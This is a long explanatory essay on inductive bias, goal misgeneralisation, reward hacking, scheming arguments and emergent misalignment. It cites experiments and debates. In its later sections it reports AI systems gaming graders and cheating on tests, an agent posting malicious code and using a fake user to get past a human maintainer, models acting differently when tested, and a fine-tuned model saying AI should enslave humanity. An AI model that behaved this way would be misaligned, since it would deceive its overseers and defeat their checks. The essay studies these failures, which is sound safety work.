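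Their simplest world model is a row of positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Keyon Vafa compares it to a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. The frog starts on the first pad. An input is a list of calls, and its state is the pad where the frog ends up. The probe has four steps:

1. Give each pad the label 0 or 1 by tossing a coin.
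2. Take a fresh copy of the pretrained network and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a small dataset. Here the dataset is 100 lists of calls, each with the label of its final pad.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other lists.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses, 100 times in all.

A small dataset can leave several labellings of the states open, so Vafa and colleagues do not mark the predictions right or wrong. They compare the predictions for pairs of inputs. If m(x) is a copy's prediction for the input x, and φ(x) is the state of x, the two scores are:

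respecting state = probability that m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)

distinguishing state = probability that m(x) ≠ m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

A case with only two pads shows why the probe needs both.

| Learner | Same prediction when the pad is the same | Different predictions when the pads differ |
|---|---|---|
| works out the pad and gives its label | 100% | 50% |
| gives every list the same label | 100% | 0% |
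| tosses a coin for each new list | 50% | 50% |

The learner that works out which pad the frog is on cannot score above 50% in the last column, because the two pads get the same label in half of all cases. The learner with one fixed answer matches its score on respecting state, and the coin-tosser matches its score on distinguishing state, although neither keeps track of the frog. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

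### Lily pads and Othello

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next call on a row of five lily pads and the next move in Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white pieces on an 8 × 8 board. The state in Othello is the arrangement of the pieces. The networks' top prediction was legal every time on the lily pads and at least 99.2% of the time in Othello, but they did much worse on the probe.

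| Network | Pads: respecting | Pads: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

With only two or three pads, the scores were high. They fell as Vafa and colleagues added pads, and the transformer did worst.

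The networks seem to have grouped states by which moves are legal. On the lily pads, the legal moves depend only on whether the frog is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. In Othello, many different boards allow the same moves. The transformer's distinguishing score was 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones, and all five networks scored higher on pairs with different legal moves in both problems. Pretraining on Othello had rewarded only legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong but still produced one with the right set of legal moves.

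It is less clear how well these scores predict usefulness. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores also did better on three new Othello tasks, such as judging which colour has more pieces, but their results include exceptions. The LSTM scored lower than the RNN on both measures but did better on all three tasks. An untrained transformer scored at least as well as the pretrained one (0.708 and 0.843) but did worse on all three. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data, so comparisons between networks make sense only under identical settings. With 10 examples instead of 100, the transformer's Othello scores were 0.862 and 0.363, and with 500 they were 0.578 and 0.853.

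### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated solar systems with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own *token*, a symbol from a fixed list like the vocabulary of a language model. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences (20 billion tokens) to predict the next position.

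The predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For predictions one step ahead, the average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These vary continuously, so Vafa and colleagues measured how far apart the predictions for two inputs were, instead of whether they were equal. They fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of the state, and compared the copies with an *oracle*, a small model given the true state. If the network had extrapolated from the state, the copies' predictions would have been close together wherever the oracle's were. Instead,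 the copies often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

They also tested it on the force itself. Newton's law says that the force between a star and a planet is

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the true forces at 1% of the positions in our own solar system, and its predictions for the remaining positions were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied *symbolic regression*, in which a program searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. Five samples of the network's predictions gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. For comparison,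 an oracle predicted each force from the two most similar states in the training data. The same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

The strange formulas are good evidence that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but not that the network calculates cosines of masses. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and if its predictions follow no short formula, the search may well return a different formula for each sample.

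The oracle arguably had an unfair advantage. The force on a light planet depends on the planet's own mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could not work it out from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals the ratio of their masses. That network did no better on the probe, and the search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ. Three language models from 2025 also made mostly poor predictions in a small test that gave them a planet's positions and ten force values without explaining what the values were.

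### Three changes to the design

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in how the network receives and processes positions. They used a simpler task with one planet per system, one time interval and a star whose mass never changes.

Liu and colleagues first examined the tokens. Each bin starts training with its own random numbers, so neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than distant ones. They tested the network that Vafa and colleagues had released with a *linear probe*, which finds the weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that best reproduces a quantity. The probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. In experiments with simple waves, using fewer bins or more data improved the map the network learned. Doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times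 as much data to keep the map's quality the same.

An alternative to tokens is to give the network the coordinates as continuous numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens predicted better. To predict far ahead, a network has to use its own predictions as inputs, and with continuous coordinates, small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the star or flew away. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict the right next position from slightly wrong earlier ones. With a well-chosen amount of noise, continuous coordinates predicted better than tokens at every dataset size they tried.

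Finally, they varied the *context length*, the number of past positions that the network can use. Two are enough to predict the next position with Newton's law. Suppose a planet circles a star at distance 1, in units where gravity at that distance causes an acceleration of 1. If its position is recorded every 0.2 units of time, the last two positions might be (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0).

- Without gravity, the planet would repeat its last step. Doubling the current position and subtracting the previous one gives (1.020, 0.199).
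- Gravity pulls it towards the star at (0, 0) and shifts it by about 1 × 0.2² = 0.04. This gives (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

In *Physics 1 -- Attention can't exactly simulate uniform linear motion*, Liu found that even without gravity, a single attention layer can only approximate the step, because the step requires a subtraction and attention weights are always positive.

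Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look in the trained networks for Newton's gravitational force and for the parameters of Kepler's ellipse, which are the lengths of its two axes and the direction and degree of its elongation.

| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results. The networks with longer contexts also predicted future positions more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which affects a calculation based on two points more than an ellipse fitted to many.

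### Better prediction with the other mechanism

A designer who chose between these networks by accuracy would have picked the one that encodes Kepler's ellipses. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) reports a similar gap between performance and mechanism in agents that learn to predict the effects of their actions. These agents scored well on simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole. But when one agent working from images had to plan with its learned predictions alone, without the other parts that training had tuned to the task, its performance dropped sharply on two of three tasks.

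Whether the ellipse is a worse mechanism depends on the use. If a spacecraft briefly fires its engine, an ellipse fitted to its last 100 positions will mix the old orbit with the new one, while a calculation from forces needs only two positions after the burn. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based networks will cope better with unfamiliar situations for this kind of reason. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a commentary on the paper, Liu adds that people catch balls without solving Newton's equations, and that many world models can be equally good at a single task such as predicting orbits. Training on more varied tasks might narrow the choice, because ellipses don't help with chaotic motion.

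Context length gives the designer control over the network's bias through a single number, which the architecture enforces and the designer can change without altering the data. But Liu and colleagues tried a context of two, and could foresee its effect, only because they already knew Newton's law. Their simplified task also helped. If the star's mass varied, as it did in the experiments of Vafa and colleagues, the network would need at least a third position to work out the size of the shift caused by gravity. A designer who did not know the physics would have had no reason to prefer two positions to 100, and the prediction errors would have favored the wrong choice. Liu also notes that a hard limit on context is undesirable in tasks such as video generation, where scenes must stay consistent over a long time.

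### What a linear probe can show

An R² of 0.999 shows that a simple formula can extract the force from the network's internal numbers. It does not show that the network uses the force to make its predictions. Rearranging the two-step calculation above gives

acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position)/0.2².

A linear probe can therefore recover the direction and size of the pull along each axis from any network whose internal numbers contain its two inputs and an accurate prediction, however it calculated that prediction. This does not explain why the score was lower for the longer context, so the context length did change how the network represents orbits. But the probe results don't show whether the network uses the force to calculate its answer or the force is a by-product of that answer.

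To test whether a network uses a quantity that a probe can recover, researchers can alter the internal numbers that encode it and see whether the output changes as expected. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, did this with a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced the part of the internal numbers that encodes energy with its value from a different swing. The resulting change in the network's next prediction had practically no correlation (−0.01) with the change in energy. When they attached a new output that predicts how high the pendulum will swing, which does depend on energy, the correlation was 0.97. They also warn that such a swap can appear to work for purely algebraic reasons if the quantity is nearly a weighted sum of the outputs. The force on a planet is close to such a sum,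 so even an intervention would need careful controls.

The way researchers fit a probe also matters. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that an ordinary linear probe can put most of its weight on patterns that the network ignores. The weight on each independent pattern of activity is

weight = c/(v + p),

where c measures how closely the pattern goes together with the target, v is how much the pattern varies, and p is an optional penalty on large weights. If c is 0.001 and v is 0.0001, the weight is 10 without a penalty and about 0.01 with a penalty of 0.1. In a small transformer, the probe without a penalty decoded its target almost perfectly, but changing the network's internal numbers along the direction it had found barely affected the output. A probe with a suitable penalty decoded the target less accurately and steered the output mostly as intended.

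Linear probes are more informative when combined with interventions. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) considered three numerical methods a transformer might use to predict the motion of a weight on a spring. Linear probes found traces of all three. They then replaced some of the transformer's internal numbers with ones calculated from each method, and this worked far better for one method than for the other two. They suspect the traces of the other two methods were by-products.

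The two orbit studies therefore do not contradict each other. Vafa and colleagues tested what a network learns next from a few examples, while Liu and colleagues tested what its internal numbers contain. The linear probes alone do not show whether the network with a context of two would also learn forces quickly from a small dataset, the ability that Vafa and colleagues found missing.

### Testing without a known answer

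Both methods require someone to propose a candidate, either a quantity for a linear probe to look for or a rule that assigns inputs to states for the inductive bias probe. Vafa and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest testing several candidates, as they did with legal moves in Othello. In the MIT article, Vafa hopes that good results on problems with known answers will justify more confidence where "we don't really know what the truth is". This is a reasonable way to compare training methods, but it assumes that a method's bias suits the unknown problem as well as the known ones. For example, a context of two positions suits a planet orbiting a star of fixed mass but would fail if the mass varied.

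The inductive bias probe can check a specific suspicion even without a complete world model. Suppose a cook wants a network to judge oats by heat alone and worries that it relies on brightness. The cook can label hot and cold bowls by tossing a coin, fine-tune a copy of the network on a few of them, and repeat this many times. If the copies often give different predictions for hot, bright bowls and hot, dull ones, the network is biased towards using something other than heat. But the cook will find a dependence on brightness only if the test bowls differ in brightness, so the test covers only the features the cook thought to vary.

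## Why good behaviour in training does not settle behaviour in use

Developers mostly judge a network by what it does on inputs they can check, then release it into situations they cannot check. The cook who worries about brightness faces a small version of this safety problem. A four-premise argument explains why releasing networks this way is risky. It concerns *policies*, hypotheses that map each situation to an action.

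1. The training data fit several policies that act differently in situations the system meets later.
2. The learner's inductive bias determines which of these policies training produces.
3. Some of these policies are harmful.
4. Developers of deep networks cannot yet state this bias well or foresee its effects.

If all four premises are true, good behaviour in training does not by itself show that a system is safe. The system may still be safe, and other evidence may show that it is.

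The oats example illustrates the first premise, since eight rules fit the five tastings. Experiments with game-playing networks are more persuasive, because most of those eight rules look contrived and a sceptic may doubt that real networks learn anything like them.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *reinforcement learning*, a network called an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for the results. Training adjusts its weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. A program generates new levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few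 of them.

In the training levels, the coin always sat at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Getting the coin and moving right had earned the same reward on every training level, and the agent had learned to move right.

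In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. An agent that loses its skills in unfamiliar situations can only cause accidents, whereas one that keeps them can cause much worse outcomes by using them to pursue the wrong goal.

A further test showed that "the agent learned to move right" is too simple, because the two parts of its network had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same levels and rewards. The *actor* chose the moves, and the *critic* estimated how much reward was still to come. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues attribute this difference to different inductive biases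 in the two parts.

The agent's score on the new levels can be misleading, because an agent running to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have scored higher because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

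Other experiments show how hard it is to guess which substitute a network will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as red crosses and black rings in mazes, and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. The reward in both experiments was correct and favoured neither feature.

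Brown and Young also trained most of their agents on two goals, one after the other. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could significantly change what the agent ended up pursuing. As in the two-weight model, the first stage became part of the inductive bias for the second.

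### A language model that learns to choose A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a version of CoinRun for language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions in which option A was always correct. They used reinforcement learning to train small models from three families, rewarding them for choosing the correct option and using the right format. Every reward was accurate, but a model that always chose A would earn as much as one that solved every problem.

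The test had 135 new problems with the correct answer in random positions. Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% right after training on shuffled options. After training on questions whose answer was always A, it chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. Accuracy fell from 82% to 31% for the larger Llama 3.1-8B. But the larger Qwen2.5 models still solved the problems, even though always choosing A would have earned them the same reward during training.

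Missing a coin or failing a mathematics quiz does little harm, so the third premise needs more support. Mishra and colleagues also gave the models a choice between a harmful option and honest work. After training on the questions whose answer was always A, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. Before this training, it almost never chose the harmful option in either position. This result comes from a single prompt and the most susceptible model, and the model clearly had no preference for harm. But it shows how a policy learned entirely from correct answers to harmless questions can lead to a harmful choice elsewhere.

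### Scoring well and helping

The most important current example is the large language models that companies use as agents. Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training such models on people's ratings of their answers. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can. He thinks this could lead agents to seek power and cover their tracks in pursuit of goals that are only correlated with reward.

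Christiano expanded on this warning in November at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, alongside the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports their argument that training rewards models for high scores instead of teaching them to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude model posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent used a fake user to argue that the request was reasonable.

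"Do what the user wants" and "do what the grader will score highly" are two policies in the sense of the first premise. They produce the same output whenever the most helpful output also scores highest, but they differ when the grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit, and perhaps when nobody is grading.

Grading mistakes make this case worse than CoinRun. The coin reward favoured neither policy, but a grader that a model can fool gives the second policy more reward during training. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found that agents earn higher rewards through both honest work and rule-breaking. In one task, reinforcement learning led agents to do more real work, but also to profit more often from unauthorised use of resources. In another, where the reward depended on the agents' own reports, the reported score rose almost to its maximum while actual repairs declined. The first premise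 assumes only that the data fail to rule out the harmful policy, so it understates the problem for systems trained with graders that can be fooled.

### Broader training and testing

An obvious answer to the first premise is to train on more varied data, and this works well in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to find them anywhere. With the method in *CoinRun*, an agent learned to seek the coin by continuing to train on levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving rewards from those levels.

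These researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem, but a designer who doesn't know which feature the agent relies on may vary everything else. Adding a little variety may also not be enough. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent had to find cheese that was at first always near the upper right corner of a maze. They gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

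*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that explains how this can happen. Suppose an agent scores between 0 and 1 on each maze, and the cheese is in the corner in all but 1 in 1,000 of the training mazes. An agent that always heads for the corner loses nothing on the mazes with cheese there and at most 1 point on each of the others, so its average loss is at most 0.001. If training stops once the average score is within 0.001 of the best possible, it can produce this agent, which may then fail in every maze where the cheese is elsewhere. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Whether it happens depends on the system's inductive bias, which may be why 2% was enough in CoinRun.

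Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy that does not require the designer to know the wrong goal in advance. During training, a second program looks for levels where the agent has high *regret*, the difference between the best achievable score and its own, and gives it more of them. If the agent ignores the cheese, the program soon finds mazes with the cheese far from the corner. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is nearly as low as possible will score nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, existing algorithms of this kind were more robust than ordinary training, but they did not always find such an agent and sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal.

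The method requires the designer to build the revealing levels and reward the agent correctly in them. This is easy when the task is finding cheese in a maze. For an agent that does open-ended office work, the revealing cases may be the ones where the grader can't tell good work from bad.

Broader testing has a further limit if a model can recognise a test. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for. Testers can vary the position of a coin, but they cannot remove the fact that the model is being tested. They can only make the test hard to distinguish from real use, which becomes more difficult as models get better at noticing differences.

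### A favourable bias

Even if the second premise is true, the inductive bias may usually select the policy that developers want. Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that it does, because deep learning would not be economically useful unless it strongly favoured networks that generalise the way people want. The larger Qwen2.5 models support this view, since they learned to solve the problems even though a simpler policy would have earned the same reward.

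But Llama 3.1-8B received the same kind of training and learned to choose A. Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone does not determine which models are susceptible, so developers have to measure susceptibility in each model. Both kinds of model would score well on questions whose answer is always A. Economic usefulness is evidence that the bias suits tasks customers can check, but much weaker evidence about situations where mistakes are rare or hard to detect.

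A favourable bias would be much more reassuring if developers could predict it. Brown and Young have made some progress on this, and their work is the best reason to doubt the fourth premise. Their method represents an agent by a few numbers for how strongly it responds to features such as "red" or "cross". It simulates how training would change these numbers and uses the result to predict which of two objects the agent will choose in a new maze. The predictions were accurate even for types of training sequence that the researchers had not used to fit the method.

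This worked in small mazes where the researchers knew all the shapes and colours in advance. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a large language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that developers cannot fully predict or control which behaviours a model will show. Even in the orbit experiments, researchers could predict the effect of a shorter context only because they already knew Newton's law.

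### Models that understand what was intended

One possible objection to the third premise is that harmful misreadings are no longer realistic for capable models. The agent in CoinRun had no understanding of what its designers wanted, but a language model has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and can often explain the purpose of an instruction better than the person who gave it.

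*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) offers evidence on both sides. It gave seven models a programming task in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five of them cheated in 88% of the relevant episodes, passing the test at the expense of the specification. The two Claude models followed the specification without further instructions. The researchers then added one sentence clarifying whether the test or the specification had priority. With that sentence, no model cheated in any of the 280 episodes, and in 279 the models left the test failing and reported the conflict.

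All seven models could therefore resolve the conflict honestly, but five did so only after someone had noticed and removed the ambiguity. Some of the five produced reasoning that described the tests as "the source of truth", or treated the rule against cheating as applying only to normal cases. This suggests that their reasoning took the rule into account and then justified an exception to it. The Claude models behaved differently, which suggests that developers can influence this tendency, although the experiment doesn't show which part of their training was responsible.

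A model can even work out the right answer and then not use it. Mishra and colleagues used an automated judge to find cases where a model's written reasoning supported the correct answer but its final choice was wrong. This happened on about 66% of the test questions for Qwen2.5-3B after training on questions whose answer was always A, compared with 6% after training on shuffled ones. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, gave 19% and 0%. The reward depended on the chosen option and not on the reasoning, so training could change one without changing the other.

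Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that a model that can tell safety training from ordinary tasks may learn to follow safety rules only during safety training. For example, if breaking a rule raises the reward for a task from 5 to 10, and a monitor catches one violation in five and deducts 20 points, breaking the rule earns 6 on average, while following it earns 5. Understanding the rule better would not change this calculation, and might even help the model find violations that the monitor misses.

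Good behaviour is easier to obtain when a system understands its developers' intentions, because training can then select a policy that uses them. Training may still select a different policy.

### Counting possible schemers

The most serious version of the problem is *scheming*, in which a model behaves well during training to gain power later. A schemer that pretends well enough fits all the training data, so the data cannot rule it out. How likely training is to produce one therefore depends on the network's inductive bias.

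Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives several arguments for taking the possibility of scheming seriously, and Belrose and Pope quote the main ones in their criticism. According to his *counting argument*, a model that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals to get a high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training helps achieve nearly all of them. Among models that get a high reward, there are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a weaker version, the *hazy counting argument*, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason training would avoid it.

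His *simplicity argument* supports a similar conclusion. If training favours simple networks, it may favour schemers, because a schemer can have almost any goal, including a very simple one. A non-schemer's goal must match what the developers reward, which may take longer to specify.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. They use the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible sums, so almost every function that gives the right sums for those 992 problems gives wrong ones for nearly all the rest, yet the trained network generalised. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can also learn such bad functions. They deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data, and found that their weights were often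 close to those of ordinary networks. Ordinary training seems to avoid these bad solutions even though they are nearby.

Counting the rules that fit ignores the learner's preferences. In the oats example, a learner that prefers the shortest conjunction returns "hot" however many other rules fit. The networks that Mingard and colleagues trained also did not pick at random among the functions that fit.

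Counts also depend on how we describe the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. We cannot say which answer is right without knowing how the chord is chosen. The essay concludes that people who want to predict an AI's goals should study the process that selects those goals.

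### Weighing the possibilities instead

Defenders of the counting argument have a good answer to the addition example. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth argue for a corrected version that accounts for the learner's inductive bias, for example by counting settings of the weights instead of functions. Many more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks will generalise. Some commenters believe undesirable goals would still outweigh desirable ones under any reasonable weighting.

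The success of deep learning no longer refutes this version, but the version also no longer follows from the number of possible goals. It depends on how much weight a network's bias gives to each kind of goal, which nobody has measured for scheming. Another commenter points out that if most of the weight went to unintended generalisations, it would be hard to explain why image classifiers and language assistants work. The same commenter cites the CoinRun experiment in which the coin was placed at random in 2% of training levels. Countless strange policies fit that mixture of levels, but the agent learned to go for the coin.

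Neither example shows what a model that can scheme would do. Engineers can notice overfitting because the network gives wrong answers on held-out data, and they can change their methods until the problem goes away. A competent schemer gives the right answers on held-out data too. One commenter makes the related point that CoinRun's agents were far too limited to pretend to have a goal. A sufficiently capable model could behave perfectly in training with almost any goal. The evidence that networks generalise well therefore shows more clearly that they learn the *skills* developers want than why a capable model uses them.

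The simplicity argument has the same problem as "hot" and "hight". Belrose and Pope object that the argument doesn't specify a language in which the schemer's goal is simple. If we choose a language that gives short descriptions to whatever training is likely to produce, "simple" only means "likely", and the argument assumes its conclusion. They add that one could also use the argument to predict overfitting, because a network that gives the same answer to every new input is also very simple.

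Even a goal with a short description may take a lot of computation to pursue. A schemer has to work out what its developers want to see and also keep track of its own plans, whereas an honest model only has to do the first. If training favours networks that use little computation, scheming is therefore less likely. One commenter who defends the counting argument accepts this but thinks the effect could be tiny, since a model powerful enough to be dangerous would be able to plan and deceive anyway.

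### Would a network resist a sudden turn?

Belrose and Pope also give a positive reason to expect networks not to scheme. Networks tend to learn *low-frequency* functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. A schemer would need a *high-frequency* function, because it would behave well until a subtle cue showed that it was no longer in a test and could succeed, and then behave completely differently. Partly for this reason, they put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

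Two situations that differ by only a few words can produce very different activations inside a network. If a network already computes how likely someone is to check its work, a policy that depends on this quantity is as simple for the network as "hot" is for a learner with a heat feature. Small changes in input can also sharply change a language model's behaviour. In the programming experiment in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, adding a single sentence reduced cheating from 88% to zero.

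Belrose and Pope could reply that models learn to respond sharply to clear instructions because developers train them to follow instructions, whereas nothing in training rewards a sudden turn against the developers. But a turn may not need a separate reward. In CoinRun, the agent reliably reached the coin during training but often missed it in levels where the coin had been moved. The same policy, moving right, produced both behaviours. Similarly, a single long-term goal could make a model cooperate under supervision and stop when unsupervised.

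This explanation assumes that networks can acquire goals that stay the same across situations. Belrose and Pope are sceptical. They think a network learns many habits triggered by different contexts, and that its "goal" is only a convenient summary of its behaviour. The maze experiments give some evidence that such a summary can hold beyond the training data. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, fitted to the agent's choices between some pairs of objects. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the other pairs, although training had not rewarded consistent preferences. But the agents' preferences depended on which features stood out and on the order of their training, so this evidence does not support predicting goals by counting them.

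For large language models, the evidence from 2026 points more towards a desire for high scores than towards long-term plans. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* guesses that reward-centred motives now outweigh the differences in how companies try to shape their models' character. The commenter also cites research in which "exploitative grader awareness" increased during the training of recent Anthropic models. This evidence is informal, but it fits the results on cheating and Christiano's account of models that game their grading.

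A model that wants high scores and a schemer both have a reason to behave well whenever they expect a grader to notice, but the model that wants high scores need not want power later. Better graders would therefore improve its behaviour, while a schemer would have to pretend more carefully. Patel (2026), in the introduction to the interview *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

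## Steering what a language model generalises from fine-tuning

A language model fine-tuned on a small dataset can learn one bad habit from it and then behave badly in many other situations. This unwanted generalisation is easier to study than how training produces a schemer, because a competent schemer would hide what it had learned. Researchers can repeat the fine-tuning with different data, models and training methods, and some of these methods change what the model generalises.

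### Emergent misalignment

In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia, the publisher's Asian site, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to a set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When the researchers asked it for philosophical reflections, its answers included the claim that AI should enslave humanity. Nature Asia reports that the effect also appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

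Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful or flawed examples. As in the safety argument, the training data fit more than one policy. The policies "write insecure code" and "harm the user" produce the same answers when someone asks for code, but different answers when someone says they are bored.

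Two comparisons suggest that the apparent intent behind insecure code affects how much emergent misalignment results from training on it. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that very similar examples without the security flaws do not cause emergent misalignment. Insecure code also causes less of it when the requests give an educational reason for wanting the flaws. Flawed code does not harm a user who wants it for a lesson, so these examples no longer fit the policy "harm the user".

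Later studies also produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. The training answers included advice for a beginner skateboarder to start with flights of stairs and no protective gear. Tan and colleagues caused the same effect with a harmless dataset of unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

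To measure the effect, researchers usually ask a model open-ended questions many times and have a second language model, the judge, score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites research in which changing the judge or the thresholds substantially changed the measured rate for the same answers. Comparing rates within one study is therefore more reliable than comparing them between studies.

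### Predicting where the misalignment will spread

A model fine-tuned on a harmful dataset gives more harmful answers to some requests than to others. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that much of this variation was predictable before fine-tuning. They gave the original model 822 requests from real users and recorded its *activations*, the internal numbers it computes from an input. They did the same for the prompts in the harmful dataset, averaged those activations, and measured how far each user request's activations were from the average. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the requests that had been closer to the average.

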